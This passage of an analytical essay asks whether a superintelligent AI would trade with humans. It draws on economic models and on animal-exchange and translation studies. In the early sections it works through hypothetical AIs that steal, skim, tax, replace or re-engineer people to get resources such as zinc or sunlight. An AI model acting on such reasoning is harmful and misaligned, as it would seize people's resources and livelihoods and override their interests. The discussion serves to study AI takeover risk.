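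They say their proposal would fail unless humans have something to sell and the AI is short of a resource that humans don't use up. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers and use its own chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, it will do better to take the energy that people need to live. Smith called the second condition a producer-specific constraint.

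Contracts also would not restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no losses. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, and peace would leave another 20% to share. But if the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1% of resources, humans could expect about 1% from fighting and at most another 1% from an agreement.

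### When no court is strong enough

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if nobody could enforce a contract against the AI. In the model, a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. Thompson gradually removes the humans' protections.

At first, humans have a government that can punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The AI prefers stealing without punishment to trading, and prefers trading to stealing with punishment:

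S > E > −P

where S is what it gets from successful theft, E what it gets from trade, and P the punishment. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than letting it pass. If it does, the AI expects punishment and trades. Otherwise it steals.

In the second version, no government can punish the AI, but there are rival AIs of equal strength, and humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can now also skim, taking little enough that people stay. Its payoffs in each period are

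S > T > s > E

where T is what it gets by skimming and s is what it can still take after people have fled. It skims instead of stealing everything if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it places today on a unit of zinc one period later. The left side is what theft costs the AI in the next period, and the right side is what theft gains it now. With S at 100, T at 60 and s at 20, skimming is better if δ is at least 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values skimming for ever at 600 and stealing at only 280.

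In the third version, there is a single AI and people have nowhere to flee. The formula stays the same, but T is now a tax, and s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI therefore leaves people enough to keep them working. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat, and expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

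In the last version the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Now the humans move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need themselves, the AI can steal that little, ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Its payoffs are

S > E > I > s

where I is what it gets by ignoring humans and s is now what it gets by robbing people who have almost nothing. An AI that pays in advance has to wait for its zinc, which reduces the value to β × E. It will pay if β is at least I/E. If buying zinc is worth 10 and ignoring humans is worth 6, the zinc must keep at least 60% of its value despite the delay. Humans keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI takes what little they have. If the AI is too impatient, it ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

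Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because these might be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that such an AI, if it became powerful anyway, would have more reason to steal everything at once.

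The AI trades only in the first and last versions. In the middle two, it takes zinc without paying, and humans are better off only compared with losing everything. Thompson's argument that catastrophe is not certain is therefore stronger than any argument that people would be paid for their work.

### What the model leaves out

None of Thompson's payoffs includes a separate cost for explaining, checking or collecting. Adding one to the last version makes trade less likely. If arranging the purchase costs the AI 3 at the start, the zinc must keep 90% of its value over the wait, instead of 60%, for trade to be worthwhile. If it costs more than 4, even an AI that doesn't mind waiting will ignore humans, because trade was worth only 4 more than ignoring them. If assessing and collecting the tax costs 20 each period, the AI must value the next period's zinc at 75% of today's, instead of 50%, to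 prefer taxing to stealing.

A bigger gap is the assumption that the AI cannot replace the humans. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI leaves the zinc to people because its computing power is more useful for designing spacecraft. This assumes that the people stay where they are and that their land and energy have no better use. Zinc is an awkward example because the ore is already in the ground and a machine could mine it.

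If the AI can replace people, its patience no longer protects them. Imagine that it collects 60 units of zinc a year in tax, but could replace the people with machines that produce 70 a year, at a one-time cost of 500. If it values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's, the extra 10 a year is worth only 100 to it, and it keeps the people. At 99%, the extra zinc is worth 1,000, and it replaces them. The same patience that leads Thompson's AI to tax people instead of robbing them would lead this one to get rid of them. So the worst outcome doesn't require a short-sighted AI, provided that the machines are good enough.

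### The option to refuse

Payment in advance works because humans can refuse to produce more than they need. Ricardo's result relies on a similar freedom. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders people there to make wine. The dictator should still divide the work efficiently, so with Ricardo's numbers England would still weave and the two countries would together save 30 hours. But whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what the dictator wants, because their alternative to obeying is death. In a later review of the post, its author still found the idea of humans trading with a superintelligence "rather strange".

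Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, even when it doesn't pay for the worker's upkeep. The essay compares paying a superintelligence for sunlight to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, an AI wouldn't pay humans more for something than it would cost to get it elsewhere, and that price may not cover the sunlight humans need to live.

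People could therefore refuse a bad offer only if they still had the land, energy and food to fall back on subsistence, as they do in Thompson's last version. Otherwise, stopping work would hurt them much more than it would hurt the AI.

### If there is no trade

When transaction costs are high, an AI has a reason not to hire people, but what happens to those people depends on what else it could gain from them.

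A far stronger AI might ignore people. Thompson finds this plausible when people have so little that robbing them would waste energy and computing power. But an AI that wanted all the Sun's light would lose a little of it by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and argues that even a tiny loss is too much for an AI that gets nothing in return. An AI that ignored people could also harm them by accident, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less if they could define and enforce such a deal cheaply enough. High transaction costs would hurt people directly by preventing that deal.

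A far stronger AI might rob people instead of trading with them. In the hamburger and cat video example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person who makes 100 videos a day uses a million joules, with which the AI could make 50,000 videos. The post claims that the AI would try to seize this energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That seems too low, because such a chance is worth 20 joules on average, while the AI saves 1,000 joules a day by trading. If a failed attempt had no consequence except the end of trade, the AI would need a chance of about one in a thousand.

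Overhead makes robbery more tempting. If explaining and checking used up 900 of the 1,000 joules, the AI would have only 100 joules to lose, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success would be enough to make robbery worthwhile. According to the post, countries rarely face such a temptation because few are so far ahead of their neighbours at everything, much of a country's value is in people and infrastructure that are hard to take over, and leaders have to persuade their own citizens to fight.

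Overhead also favours replacing people. If the AI spends 20 a year explaining and checking human work worth 60, it gains 40, so a machine that produces 50 and needs almost no supervision is the better choice.

Finally, an AI could reduce the overhead by altering the workers, much as people might breed less demanding ants. The LessWrong reader who worried about saboteurs thought the most diligent, compliant or fearful 1% of humans might make good trading partners, but that this would still be a catastrophe. An AI might keep only such people, or engineer others to be like them, if it still needed something humans do and changing them took fewer resources than building a machine.

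## Exchange between humans and animals

People have bred and trained animals to suit their needs for thousands of years, which gives us a long record of how a smarter, stronger party deals with weaker ones. If Grace is right that we fail to trade with ants because we can't talk to them, this record should include trades with animals that can understand an offer.

Trade here means that each side gives something because it expects something back. Animals can't tell us what they expect, but we can observe whether they give less when they get less in return. Adam Smith thought animals never exchanged anything. *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006) opens by quoting his observation that dogs don't swap bones with each other.

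### Monkeys with money

Chen and colleagues taught six capuchins, small South American monkeys, to buy food with aluminium discs. A monkey entered a cage with a tray of 12 discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides, each showing some food in one hand and holding out the other empty. The monkey put a disc in one empty hand and received that person's food. The experimenters changed places after every trade, so a monkey that preferred one experimenter had to follow that person from side to side.

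Three monkeys first spent discs on apple and another food, at one disc per piece. Then the researchers gave two pieces of apple per disc and cut the monkeys' budgets to 9 or 10 discs, so that each could still afford roughly its old diet. Two monkeys responded much as human shoppers would, raising the share of discs they spent on apple from 47% to 69% and from 42% to 64%. The third spent about half its discs on apple at either price. It may not have noticed the change, and the researchers later dropped it from the study because it had become unresponsive.

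Other tests, with five monkeys, varied the difference between what a person showed and what they delivered. In one, both experimenters always gave one piece of apple, but one of them first showed two and then took a piece away. The monkeys gave 79% of their discs to the person who had shown only one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It also means that the monkeys noticed when someone delivered less than they had shown, and traded more with the other person. But they tolerated this if the offer was good enough. When the person who showed two pieces delivered both half the time, that person got 87% of the discs, against 13% for someone who reliably gave one.

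Capuchins give less to people who give them less, and they learned this without language, but slowly. The researchers waited until a monkey's choices had barely changed for five sessions, which usually took 6 to 12 sessions, or 72 to 144 trades. Even if half of those trades only confirmed what the monkey already knew, it needed 36 to 72 trades to learn terms that a person could grasp from one sentence. At half a minute per trade, each change in the price of apples would occupy two experimenters for 18 to 36 minutes.

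The monkeys also did nothing to earn their discs, and the experimenters got only data in return for the fruit. The study shows that monkeys can spend money, which is easier than doing a job to earn it.

### Chimpanzees that kept their apples

A monkey gives up nothing useful when it hands over an aluminium disc. In *Chimpanzee Autarky* (2008), Brosnan, Grady and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would give up food to get better food. All 14 chimpanzees bartered with a human experimenter, not with one another. Ten lived at a research centre in Texas and had little experience of such tests. The other four lived at a centre in Georgia, where three had received language training since infancy.

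The Texas chimpanzees had already learned to swap tokens for food, but they didn't immediately start swapping one food for another. When the experimenters gave them popcorn, which they disliked, and held up a grape, the chimpanzees offered various objects from their surroundings but rarely the popcorn. After more training, they would swap carrots for grapes. In the test sessions, each chimpanzee received 20 or 30 pieces of one food and could eat each piece or exchange it for a piece of another food.

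| Food in hand | Food on offer | How often they chose the offered food in a free choice | How often they exchanged for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot (Texas) | Grape | 90% | 93% |
| Cucumber (Texas) | Grape | 83% | 52% |
| Apple (Texas) | Grape | 79% | 2% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | Chocolate sweet | 100% | 96% |
| Sweet potato (Georgia) | Chocolate sweet | 100% | 63% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | Sweet potato | 100% | 68% |

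The chimpanzees rarely made a bad trade. None gave up a grape for a piece of apple, for example. But they missed many good trades, especially when the two foods seemed close in value. The free choice is a rough guide to how close the values were, because it shows which food a chimpanzee prefers but not by how much.

All 14 had learned how to exchange things with a human, so Brosnan and colleagues looked for a different obstacle. They suggest that a chimpanzee may be afraid of losing both foods, since it has to hand over its own first. Suppose a grape is worth 10 to the chimpanzee, and it thinks the experimenter will pay with probability p. It should exchange only if

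p × 10 > value of the food in hand

p only has to be above 20% for a carrot worth 2, but above 80% for an apple worth 8. A little distrust would therefore stop the trades with small gains and leave the others, which is roughly what happened.

The experimenters never cheated, which weakens this explanation because the chimpanzees had good reason to become more trusting. Brosnan and colleagues count the experimenters' honesty as evidence that reputation matters. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because the study had no dishonest experimenter for comparison.

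Chimpanzees also appear to lack norms of ownership. They generally respect possession, so a chimpanzee holding a carrot can usually keep it, but others don't treat the carrot as its property once it puts the carrot down. A chimpanzee therefore can't build up a stock of carrots and go looking for another with grapes to trade. Services such as grooming don't depend on ownership norms, and chimpanzees do return one another's favours over weeks or months, although they almost never swap goods spontaneously. This supports Grace's point that labour differs from objects that someone could take.

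Temptation may also be part of the explanation. An animal holding a piece of apple finds it hard not to eat it, and the paper links success at barter to self-control. Money makes it easier to resist. Chen and colleagues note that monkeys usually fail at tasks where they must reach for a small treat to get a large one, but that their capuchins had no such trouble when they paid with discs.

The chimpanzees with language training were about as reluctant to barter as the others. Four animals are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the two groups bartered different foods. Still, if communication were the only barrier, years of language training should have made a more obvious difference.

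### Ransom at a temple

At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques snatch sunglasses, shoes and phones from visitors. A macaque then steps aside and waits for someone, usually a member of the temple staff, to offer it food for the object. Nobody trained the macaques to do this, and they have probably passed the habit on for at least 30 years. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed the population of about 330 macaques on 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*.

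Young macaques are worse than adults at both stealing objects and trading them back. Juveniles succeeded in 39% of their attempted thefts and adults in 69%. When someone tried to trade for a stolen object, juveniles completed the exchange 72% of the time and adults 92%. The macaque has to stay nearby and keep the object intact, because people may stop bargaining for a broken phone.

The adults had also learned which objects people would trade for. Staff and visitors tried to barter for 99% of the electronic devices and wallets and 91% of the glasses, but only 8% of the empty containers. In an experiment, the researchers put a hat or shoe at one end of a tray and glasses or a phone at the other. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, while juveniles took it in 45 of 80, which is close to chance. Adults also waited for more food before they returned a phone or glasses than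 before they returned a hat or shoe.

This exchange fits the definition of trade because the staff member gives the macaque an egg to get the glasses back, and the macaque gives up the glasses to get the egg. Whether people gain from it depends on the starting point. Suppose the glasses are worth $50 to the visitor and the egg costs 20 cents. The exchange leaves people $49.80 better off than if the visitor had lost the glasses, but 20 cents worse off than if the temple had no macaques. The trade produces a gain in the first comparison only because the theft had already worsened the visitor's outside option.

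An AI that took people's land and then let them work to get it back would be trading with them in the same sense. It would need to communicate well to explain the offer, but people would have been better off without the AI.

The bargaining at Uluwatu works with almost no trust because the two sides exchange the goods on the spot and the staff deal with the same macaques repeatedly. *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* mentions thefts by rhesus and Tibetan macaques elsewhere, only some of which end in an exchange, so macaques that steal objects don't always sell them back.

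### Birds that lead people to honey

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax. It knows where wild bees nest, but the bees can sting it to death. People can drive off the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but first they have to find it. So the bird attracts people's attention with a chattering call and flies from tree to tree until they reach a nest. The people take the honey, and the bird eats wax that they leave behind.

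Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill and a grunt to call honeyguides, birds that lead them to bees' nests. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg, 2016) measured the call's effect. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode walked with two hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each while a loudspeaker played the call, human words or dove sounds. With the call, the chance that a bird would guide them rose from about 33% to 66%, and the chance that they would find a nest this way rose from 17% to 54%.

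The Hadza of northern Tanzania whistle instead. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played the same recordings in both countries. The table shows the share of walks on which a honeyguide offered to guide.

| Recording | Tanzania, 30-minute walks | Mozambique, 15-minute walks |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 82% | 26% |
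| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73% |
| A man calling his own name | 26% | 50% |

Each sound faded with distance at a similar rate in both places, so differences in how well it carried can't explain the results. Honeyguides have apparently learned the local signal. Hunters' calls vary even within one region. University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) reports regional dialects among 131 honey hunters from 13 villages in northern Mozambique.

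For the hunter, the signal costs almost nothing and is worth a lot. Hadza hunters find 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it. Spottiswoode and Wood combine these rates with the results of their experiment:

- With the local whistle: 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 = about 2.8 nests an hour.
- With the Yao call: 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5 = about 1.2 nests an hour.

This is good evidence for Grace's view, since the right sound more than doubles the yield. But some cooperation happens without it. In Mozambique, a bird also came on half of the walks when the recording was just a man calling his own name.

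### Who pays the bird

After harvesting honey, Yao hunters set out pieces of wax for the honeyguide, sometimes on a bed of leaves. Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014) found in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* that the Hadza instead hide, bury or burn the comb to keep the bird hungry, so that it will guide them again. The Hadza get an estimated 8 to 10% of their diet with the birds' help.

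According to traditions in several parts of Africa, a honeyguide that gets no wax takes revenge by leading people to a dangerous animal. Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked for evidence of this among the Yao. On 4 of 108 hunts in 2018, a honeyguide led people to something other than bees. They found three snakes and a dead galago, a small primate. This was no more likely where hunters had recently found nests and left them unopened, so that the birds got no wax, but the comparison included only 11 hunts. The researchers think the birds misremembered the location.

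They also doubt that a honeyguide could punish anyone effectively. It would have to recognise the person who cheated it, meet that person again and change their behaviour. Each hunter ranges over more than 800 square kilometres and deals with many birds. Where people deliberately withhold wax, the birds keep guiding them.

The Yao nevertheless leave wax for the bird. All 21 hunters whom the researchers asked said they do this to encourage it to guide people to bees again and to warn them of dangerous animals. Their behavior therefore fits the definition of trade, even if the bird would have come back anyway. The bird's behavior fits less well, because young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, before anyone has rewarded them, although experience can strengthen or weaken the habit later.

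One reason the partnership can last when neither side can enforce it is that the two sides want different things. University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) points out that hunters take the honey and birds eat the wax, so they don't compete. Even a hunter who means to give the bird nothing will usually leave some scraps. If honeyguides ate honey, the Hadza would have a much stronger reason to chase them away. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein's proposal for contracts with AI works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't use up.

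The partnership is still disappearing from many places. Spottiswoode and Wood list beekeeping and easier access to refined sugar among the threats. Both make the bird less useful to people, no matter how well it understands their calls, much as engines made horses less useful.

### Ants in orchards

Grace's list of jobs for ants includes pest control, which people have got from ants without telling them anything. Weaver ants hunt other insects in trees. Growers in Asia put a nest in one tree and connect that tree to its neighbours with bamboo poles so that the ants can patrol the whole orchard. *1-Octanol emitted by Oecophylla smaragdina weaver ants repels and deters oviposition* traces written records of the practice to the year 304.

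*Ecosystem Services from Edible Insects in Agricultural Systems* reports that chemicals often produce higher yields than ants, but that ants are so much cheaper that profits in Thailand can be up to 47% higher with them. This isn't trade, though, because the ants are hunting for their own food and would do the same if the poles had fallen there by accident.

The grower also cannot give weaver ants instructions. *At Lunch with a Killer* reports that, in field cages, the ants reduced egg-laying by two species of fruit fly by 50% and 75%. But they also interfered with two species of wasp that attack the same flies, reducing the wasps' success by 50% and 36%. A grower could ask a human worker to leave the wasps alone, but must either accept this damage from ants or do without them.

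Ants also protect some pests. Mealybugs suck sap from vines and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. Ants drink it and drive away the wasps and beetles that would otherwise kill the mealybugs. Growers can't ask the ants to stop, but researchers in Italy have tried offering them sugar elsewhere.

In *Use of Sugar Dispensers to Disrupt Ant Attendance and Improve Biological Control*, Parrilli, Profeta and colleagues (2021) hung tubes of sugar water on vines in four vineyards, at about 120 tubes per hectare. In one vineyard, mealybugs infested 13% of the grape bunches in the plot with sugar and 73% in the plot without. In another, the figures were 17% and 43%. The other two vineyards showed no clear difference, and in one of them the researchers usually counted more ants on the vines with sugar. Unlike a manager of human workers, the researchers could not ask the ants what had gone wrong.

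Burgio, Magagnoli and colleagues (*Use of Sugar Dispensers at Lower Density*, 2025) tried 80 tubes per hectare to save work. The share of infested bunches fell by 22%, compared with 39% in the earlier trial. In pineapple fields in La Réunion, Bourel, Faustin and colleagues (*Sugar supplementation affects ant-mealybug mutualism and promotes natural enemies for mealybug control*, 2026) found 42% fewer ants on the plants and about twice as many predators where they provided sugar, but the effect on the mealybugs varied.

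The sugar given to the ants for their work costs much less than the labour of delivering it. Each tube in the 2021 trial held 175 millilitres of a 25% solution, or about 44 grams of sugar. Filling 120 tubes every two weeks from early June to early September takes seven rounds and about 37 kilograms of sugar, which costs about $55 at the price Grace uses. If each filling takes two minutes, the work takes 28 hours and costs $560 at $20 an hour, about ten times as much as the sugar. Parrilli and colleagues found the method labour-intensive, and Burgio and colleagues report that nobody sells dispensers designed for it.

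A grower who offers ants sugar also has to compete with the honeydew that pests provide. *Aphid-infested beans divert ant attendance from the rosy apple aphid* found that ants preferred imitation honeydew to plain sugar water. Poisoning the ants is cheaper. *Topics in Subtropics*, a newsletter of the University of California's agricultural service, reports that reducing ant numbers by more than 90% left about 90% fewer mealybugs on twigs and none on the fruit. None of these studies compared sugar and poison in the same field, so the figures don't show exactly how much better poison works. Unlike poison, sugar spares other insects.

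The ants don't seem to be trading their protection of mealybugs for sugar. They drink from the tube because it is there, and they aren't guarding the mealybugs while they drink. The grower expects something in return for the sugar, but the ants haven't agreed to anything. Even so, the grower sometimes gets the ants to go somewhere else, which is what Grace wanted from ants in a house. To do this, the grower needs to know what ants like but doesn't need to share any concepts with them.

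### Bees and their owners

People have solved the problem of communicating with honeybees by contracting with beekeepers instead. Almond growers, for example, pay beekeepers to bring hives to the orchard when the trees flower. The contract may require a minimum number of frames covered with bees in each hive, which an inspector can check by opening a few hives and counting. If the hives are too weak, the grower can pay less. The bees pollinate the trees as they collect nectar and pollen, without knowing about the contract.

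The transaction costs therefore fall on two humans who speak the same language. Paying by results would be hard because the size of the crop also depends on the weather, so the contract describes the hives instead.

The beekeeper receives the money because the beekeeper owns the bees. Suppose the grower pays $200 per hive, and the beekeeper spends $140 of it on feed, medicine, equipment and transport. The bees get whatever part of the $140 keeps them healthy enough to work, and the beekeeper keeps the other $60. If bees could understand instructions, the beekeeper could send them to the rows that needed them most, and the grower might pay $250, but the extra $50 would also go to the beekeeper.

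A bee colony's one way to refuse is to leave the hive. This gives the beekeeper a reason to look after the bees, but it doesn't entitle them to a share of the fee. People would be in a similar position if an AI dealt with whoever controlled them instead of with them directly.

### What a signal can arrange

A crude signal is enough when the animal already knows how to do the job and gets its reward soon afterwards. The honeyguide needs to know only that someone nearby wants honey, and capuchins and macaques exchange goods within moments. None of these animals agrees to do a new kind of job or to accept payment next week. Such agreements require both sides to remember the terms and to have enough trust to wait. Some chimpanzees hesitated to trade even when a grape was within reach.

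Language would help most when the terms change. A capuchin needs dozens of trades to learn a new price, and nobody has found a way to tell a weaver ant which insects to spare. An AI could explain either change to a person in a few seconds, so Grace is right that humans have a large advantage over animals as trading partners.

Better communication doesn't determine who benefits from an exchange. The honeyguide understands the Hadza whistle very well, but the Hadza still burn the wax it would eat. Honeybees do valuable work, and their owner collects the fee. The macaques bargain better than any of the other animals, despite doing no useful work, because they can refuse to return a visitor's phone.

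## What language barriers cost in human trade

People who share a language can tell each other that a price has changed, which they can't tell a capuchin. Economists have measured how much sharing a language changes what human traders buy from each other. Because these traders already share most of their concepts, the results show what words add when understanding is already possible. We can't infer from them how trade would work with a partner that lacks those concepts, as ants do.

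### A better translator on eBay

In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with a new system for its Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America, who shop on its American site. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, treated this as a natural experiment, a change that affects some people and not others without researchers arranging it. The new system began translating buyers' search terms into English in May and listing titles into Spanish in July. Bing had already done both, so buyers went from fairly good translation to better translation. For example, Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system produced "women's clothing". According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the share of Spanish titles that language experts accepted rose from 82% to 90%.

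Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the growth of American exports to these countries with the growth of exports to countries where eBay had not changed its translator. Subtracting one from the other removes anything that affected both groups, such as the Christmas season. In the six months after the change, the number of items Americans sold to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% relative to the other countries. Revenue rose by only 13.1%, because prices fell slightly.

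An advertising campaign in Latin America could have had the same effect, although the number of new buyers there did not rise unusually. The 2019 journal version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues deals with this problem better by comparing listings with titles of different lengths, and it gives a lower figure of 10.9%. A bad translator is more likely to make mistakes in a long title, so better translation should help listings with long titles most, whereas advertising should help all listings. Exports rose by 1.06% for each extra word in the title, or roughly 11% for a title of ten words. The 17.5% figure may be higher partly because it includes the benefit of better search, which a comparison of titles can miss.

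The 2018 estimates differ by type of goods and buyer:

| Group with the larger rise | Rise in items sold | Group with the smaller rise | Rise in items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied goods, such as antiques and clothes | 18.7% | Standard goods, such as phones and books | 12.5% |
| Items under $10 | 19.3% | Items at $200 or more | 13.4% |
| Buyers who had spent less than $2,500 in the past year | 17.6% | Buyers who had spent more | 11.5% |

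Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this with a small model. A buyer who values an item at w and has to pay p will buy it only if

w − p > s

where s is the cost of finding and understanding a listing in a foreign language. Suppose buyers usually pay 80% of what an item is worth to them. A jacket worth $30 then leaves $6 to cover the cost of understanding the listing, and a toy worth $5 leaves $1. If that cost is $2, the buyer gets the jacket and gives up on the toy. A translator that cuts it to 50 cents adds the sale of the toy and changes nothing for the jacket.

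The difference w − p is a break-even overhead, but here the buyer is a person. A fixed cost per deal hurts small deals most, as with the lawyer's two-minute letter. People who sold small jobs to an AI would therefore benefit most from a common language.

eBay changed its translator in other regions that year too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that British exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9%, and that exports from English-speaking countries to Russia rose by 17.1%. The Russian figure is less reliable because Russia annexed Crimea soon after the change and sanctions followed.

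Critics writing on the economics site VoxEU doubted that trade as a whole had grown. Latin Americans may have bought things on eBay that they would otherwise have bought from other American firms, or American sellers may have sold less to the rest of the world. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they compared eBay's sales with all American exports to the same countries, but this does not answer the objection. eBay handles about 1.4% of American exports in the categories it sells, so even if other American exporters lost all the sales that eBay gained, the loss would be too small to notice in the total.

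A buyer who switches from one seller to another gains only the difference between the two offers, which may be far less than the price. The rise in exports is good evidence that language barriers prevent some deals, but it is a poor measure of the gains from trade.

### Experiments with newer AI

A large cross-border shopping platform has since tested newer AI on its customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven of its experiments from 2023 and 2024. One involved about 1.8 million shoppers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. The platform randomly assigned some shoppers to basic translation and the rest to an AI that worked out what they wanted before translating. The AI raised sales by an estimated 2.9%, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to nearly 6%.

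The gain is much smaller than eBay's. This may be because improvements matter less as translation gets better, but the two platforms also differed in goods, languages and methods, and this one improved only the translation of search terms. Assigning shoppers at random gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing countries.

Another experiment covered about 200,000 customers who did not speak English and sought help from the platform's English-speaking staff in the Philippines. Live AI translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%, according to the platform's own analysis, which gives no margin of error. Hiring native speakers for each market would cost about three times as much as the Filipino staff. Before it had AI translation, the platform evidently didn't think a common language was worth the extra cost for most of these conversations.

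The largest effect in the seven experiments was a 16.3% rise in sales from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions in any language before they bought. Shoppers in the comparison group got an automatic message that no service was available, so the 16.3% measures the value of having someone to ask. It is several times the gain from better search translation, which suggests that an AI giving people instructions should focus more on answering their questions than on perfecting its wording.

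Translation also affects who can sell their work. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) reports on a working paper which found that generative AI helps freelancers who are not native English speakers compete with those who are. The critics on VoxEU had asked whether machine translation would ever be good enough for trading firms to lose interest in hiring native speakers. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment declined in American regions where more people used Google Translate, and that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in general.

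Forecasts for trade as a whole don't separate out the effect of language. Global Trade Review's *AI could boost trade by nearly 40%* reports on a World Trade Organization study whose coordinator lists lower language barriers alongside cheaper logistics, better matching and easier compliance checks.

### Countries that share a language

Economists have long estimated the value of a common language with the gravity model, which gets its name from a likeness to Newton's law. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. A simple version is

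log(trade) = a + b × log(size of both economies) − c × log(distance) + d × L

where L is 1 if the countries share a language and 0 if they don't. Researchers choose the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the trade figures for many pairs of countries. A common language then multiplies trade by eᵈ, so if d is 0.5, countries that share a language trade 65% more. Egger and Lassmann (2012), in *The language effect in international trade*, collected 701 estimates of the language effect from 81 articles and found that a common language raises trade by 44% on average.

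Countries that share a language usually have other things in common that could also increase trade. Britain and Australia, for example, have similar legal systems, a common history and many families with members in both countries. Researchers add terms for the influences they can measure, such as colonial ties, but d still includes the effects of the rest, which makes language look more important than it is. Averaging 701 estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

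Measuring language badly can bias the result in the other direction. L often records only whether two countries share an official language, so Sweden and the Netherlands get a 0 even though Swedish and Dutch firms can easily do business in English.

Melitz and Toubal (2014), in *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, replaced the usual yes-or-no measure of a common language with separate measures of native language, spoken language, official language and the similarity between languages. A common native language often comes with ethnic ties and trust. If many people in both countries speak the same language, native or not, they can talk directly. A common official language makes translations and interpreters easier to find, even for people who don't speak it. Melitz and Toubal found that the combined effect of these influences on trade is at least twice what the usual measure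 suggests, and that ease of communication affects trade separately from ethnicity and trust.

The critics on VoxEU use these results to estimate how much translation could increase trade. They put d at about 1 for spoken and official language together, which means about 170% more trade. About a third of that d comes from official language, the part they think machine translation could replace. A d of 0.33 means 39% more trade. Jacques Melitz had already found in *Language and foreign trade* (2008) that direct communication explains far more trade than translation does.

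An AI that speaks fluent Polish can talk to a Polish worker directly, so it should get some of the remaining two thirds too. How much depends on why direct communication helps. It matters at least as much for goods priced on a commodity exchange, such as copper, as for complicated products, even though there is little to explain about copper. The explanation on VoxEU is that shipments arrive late or spoiled, and a buyer who has to go to court abroad is better off knowing the seller's language. If so, part of the value of language depends on having a court that can enforce its decision. That part may be missing in trade with Thompson's superintelligence, which could break a contract and keep the zinc however well it spoke Polish.

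For varied goods, where buyers know their suppliers, a common native language and a common religion have a separate effect on trade. Within Europe, countries also trade more if their people are similar in average height, hair colour and head shape. Melitz and Toubal interpret this as people preferring to deal with others like themselves. An AI can't get this advantage by learning a language, though people might come to trust it for other reasons, such as a long record of paying on time.

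All these estimates describe how countries choose among trading partners, so they have the same weakness as the bakery example. Better translation might even reduce foreign trade. If it removed every misunderstanding between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss, they might buy more from each other and less from Germany and France.

### Language beside the other costs

To compare language with freight or tariffs, economists calculate what tax would reduce trade by the same amount. In the gravity model, a tax at rate t divides trade by

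(1 + t)^(σ − 1)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch to another country's goods when prices change. If σ is 8, a 7% tax divides trade by 1.07⁷, which is about 1.6. This is close to the effect of not sharing a language when d is 0.5.

James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop (2004) brought many such estimates together in *Trade Costs* to work out how much trade costs add to the price of a manufactured good on its way from a factory in one rich country to a buyer in another.

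| Cost | Addition to the price |
|---|---|
| Transport | 21% |
| Tariffs and other trade policy | 8% |
| Language | 7% |
| Different currencies | 14% |
| Getting information | 6% |
| Security | 3% |
| Wholesale and retail | 55% |

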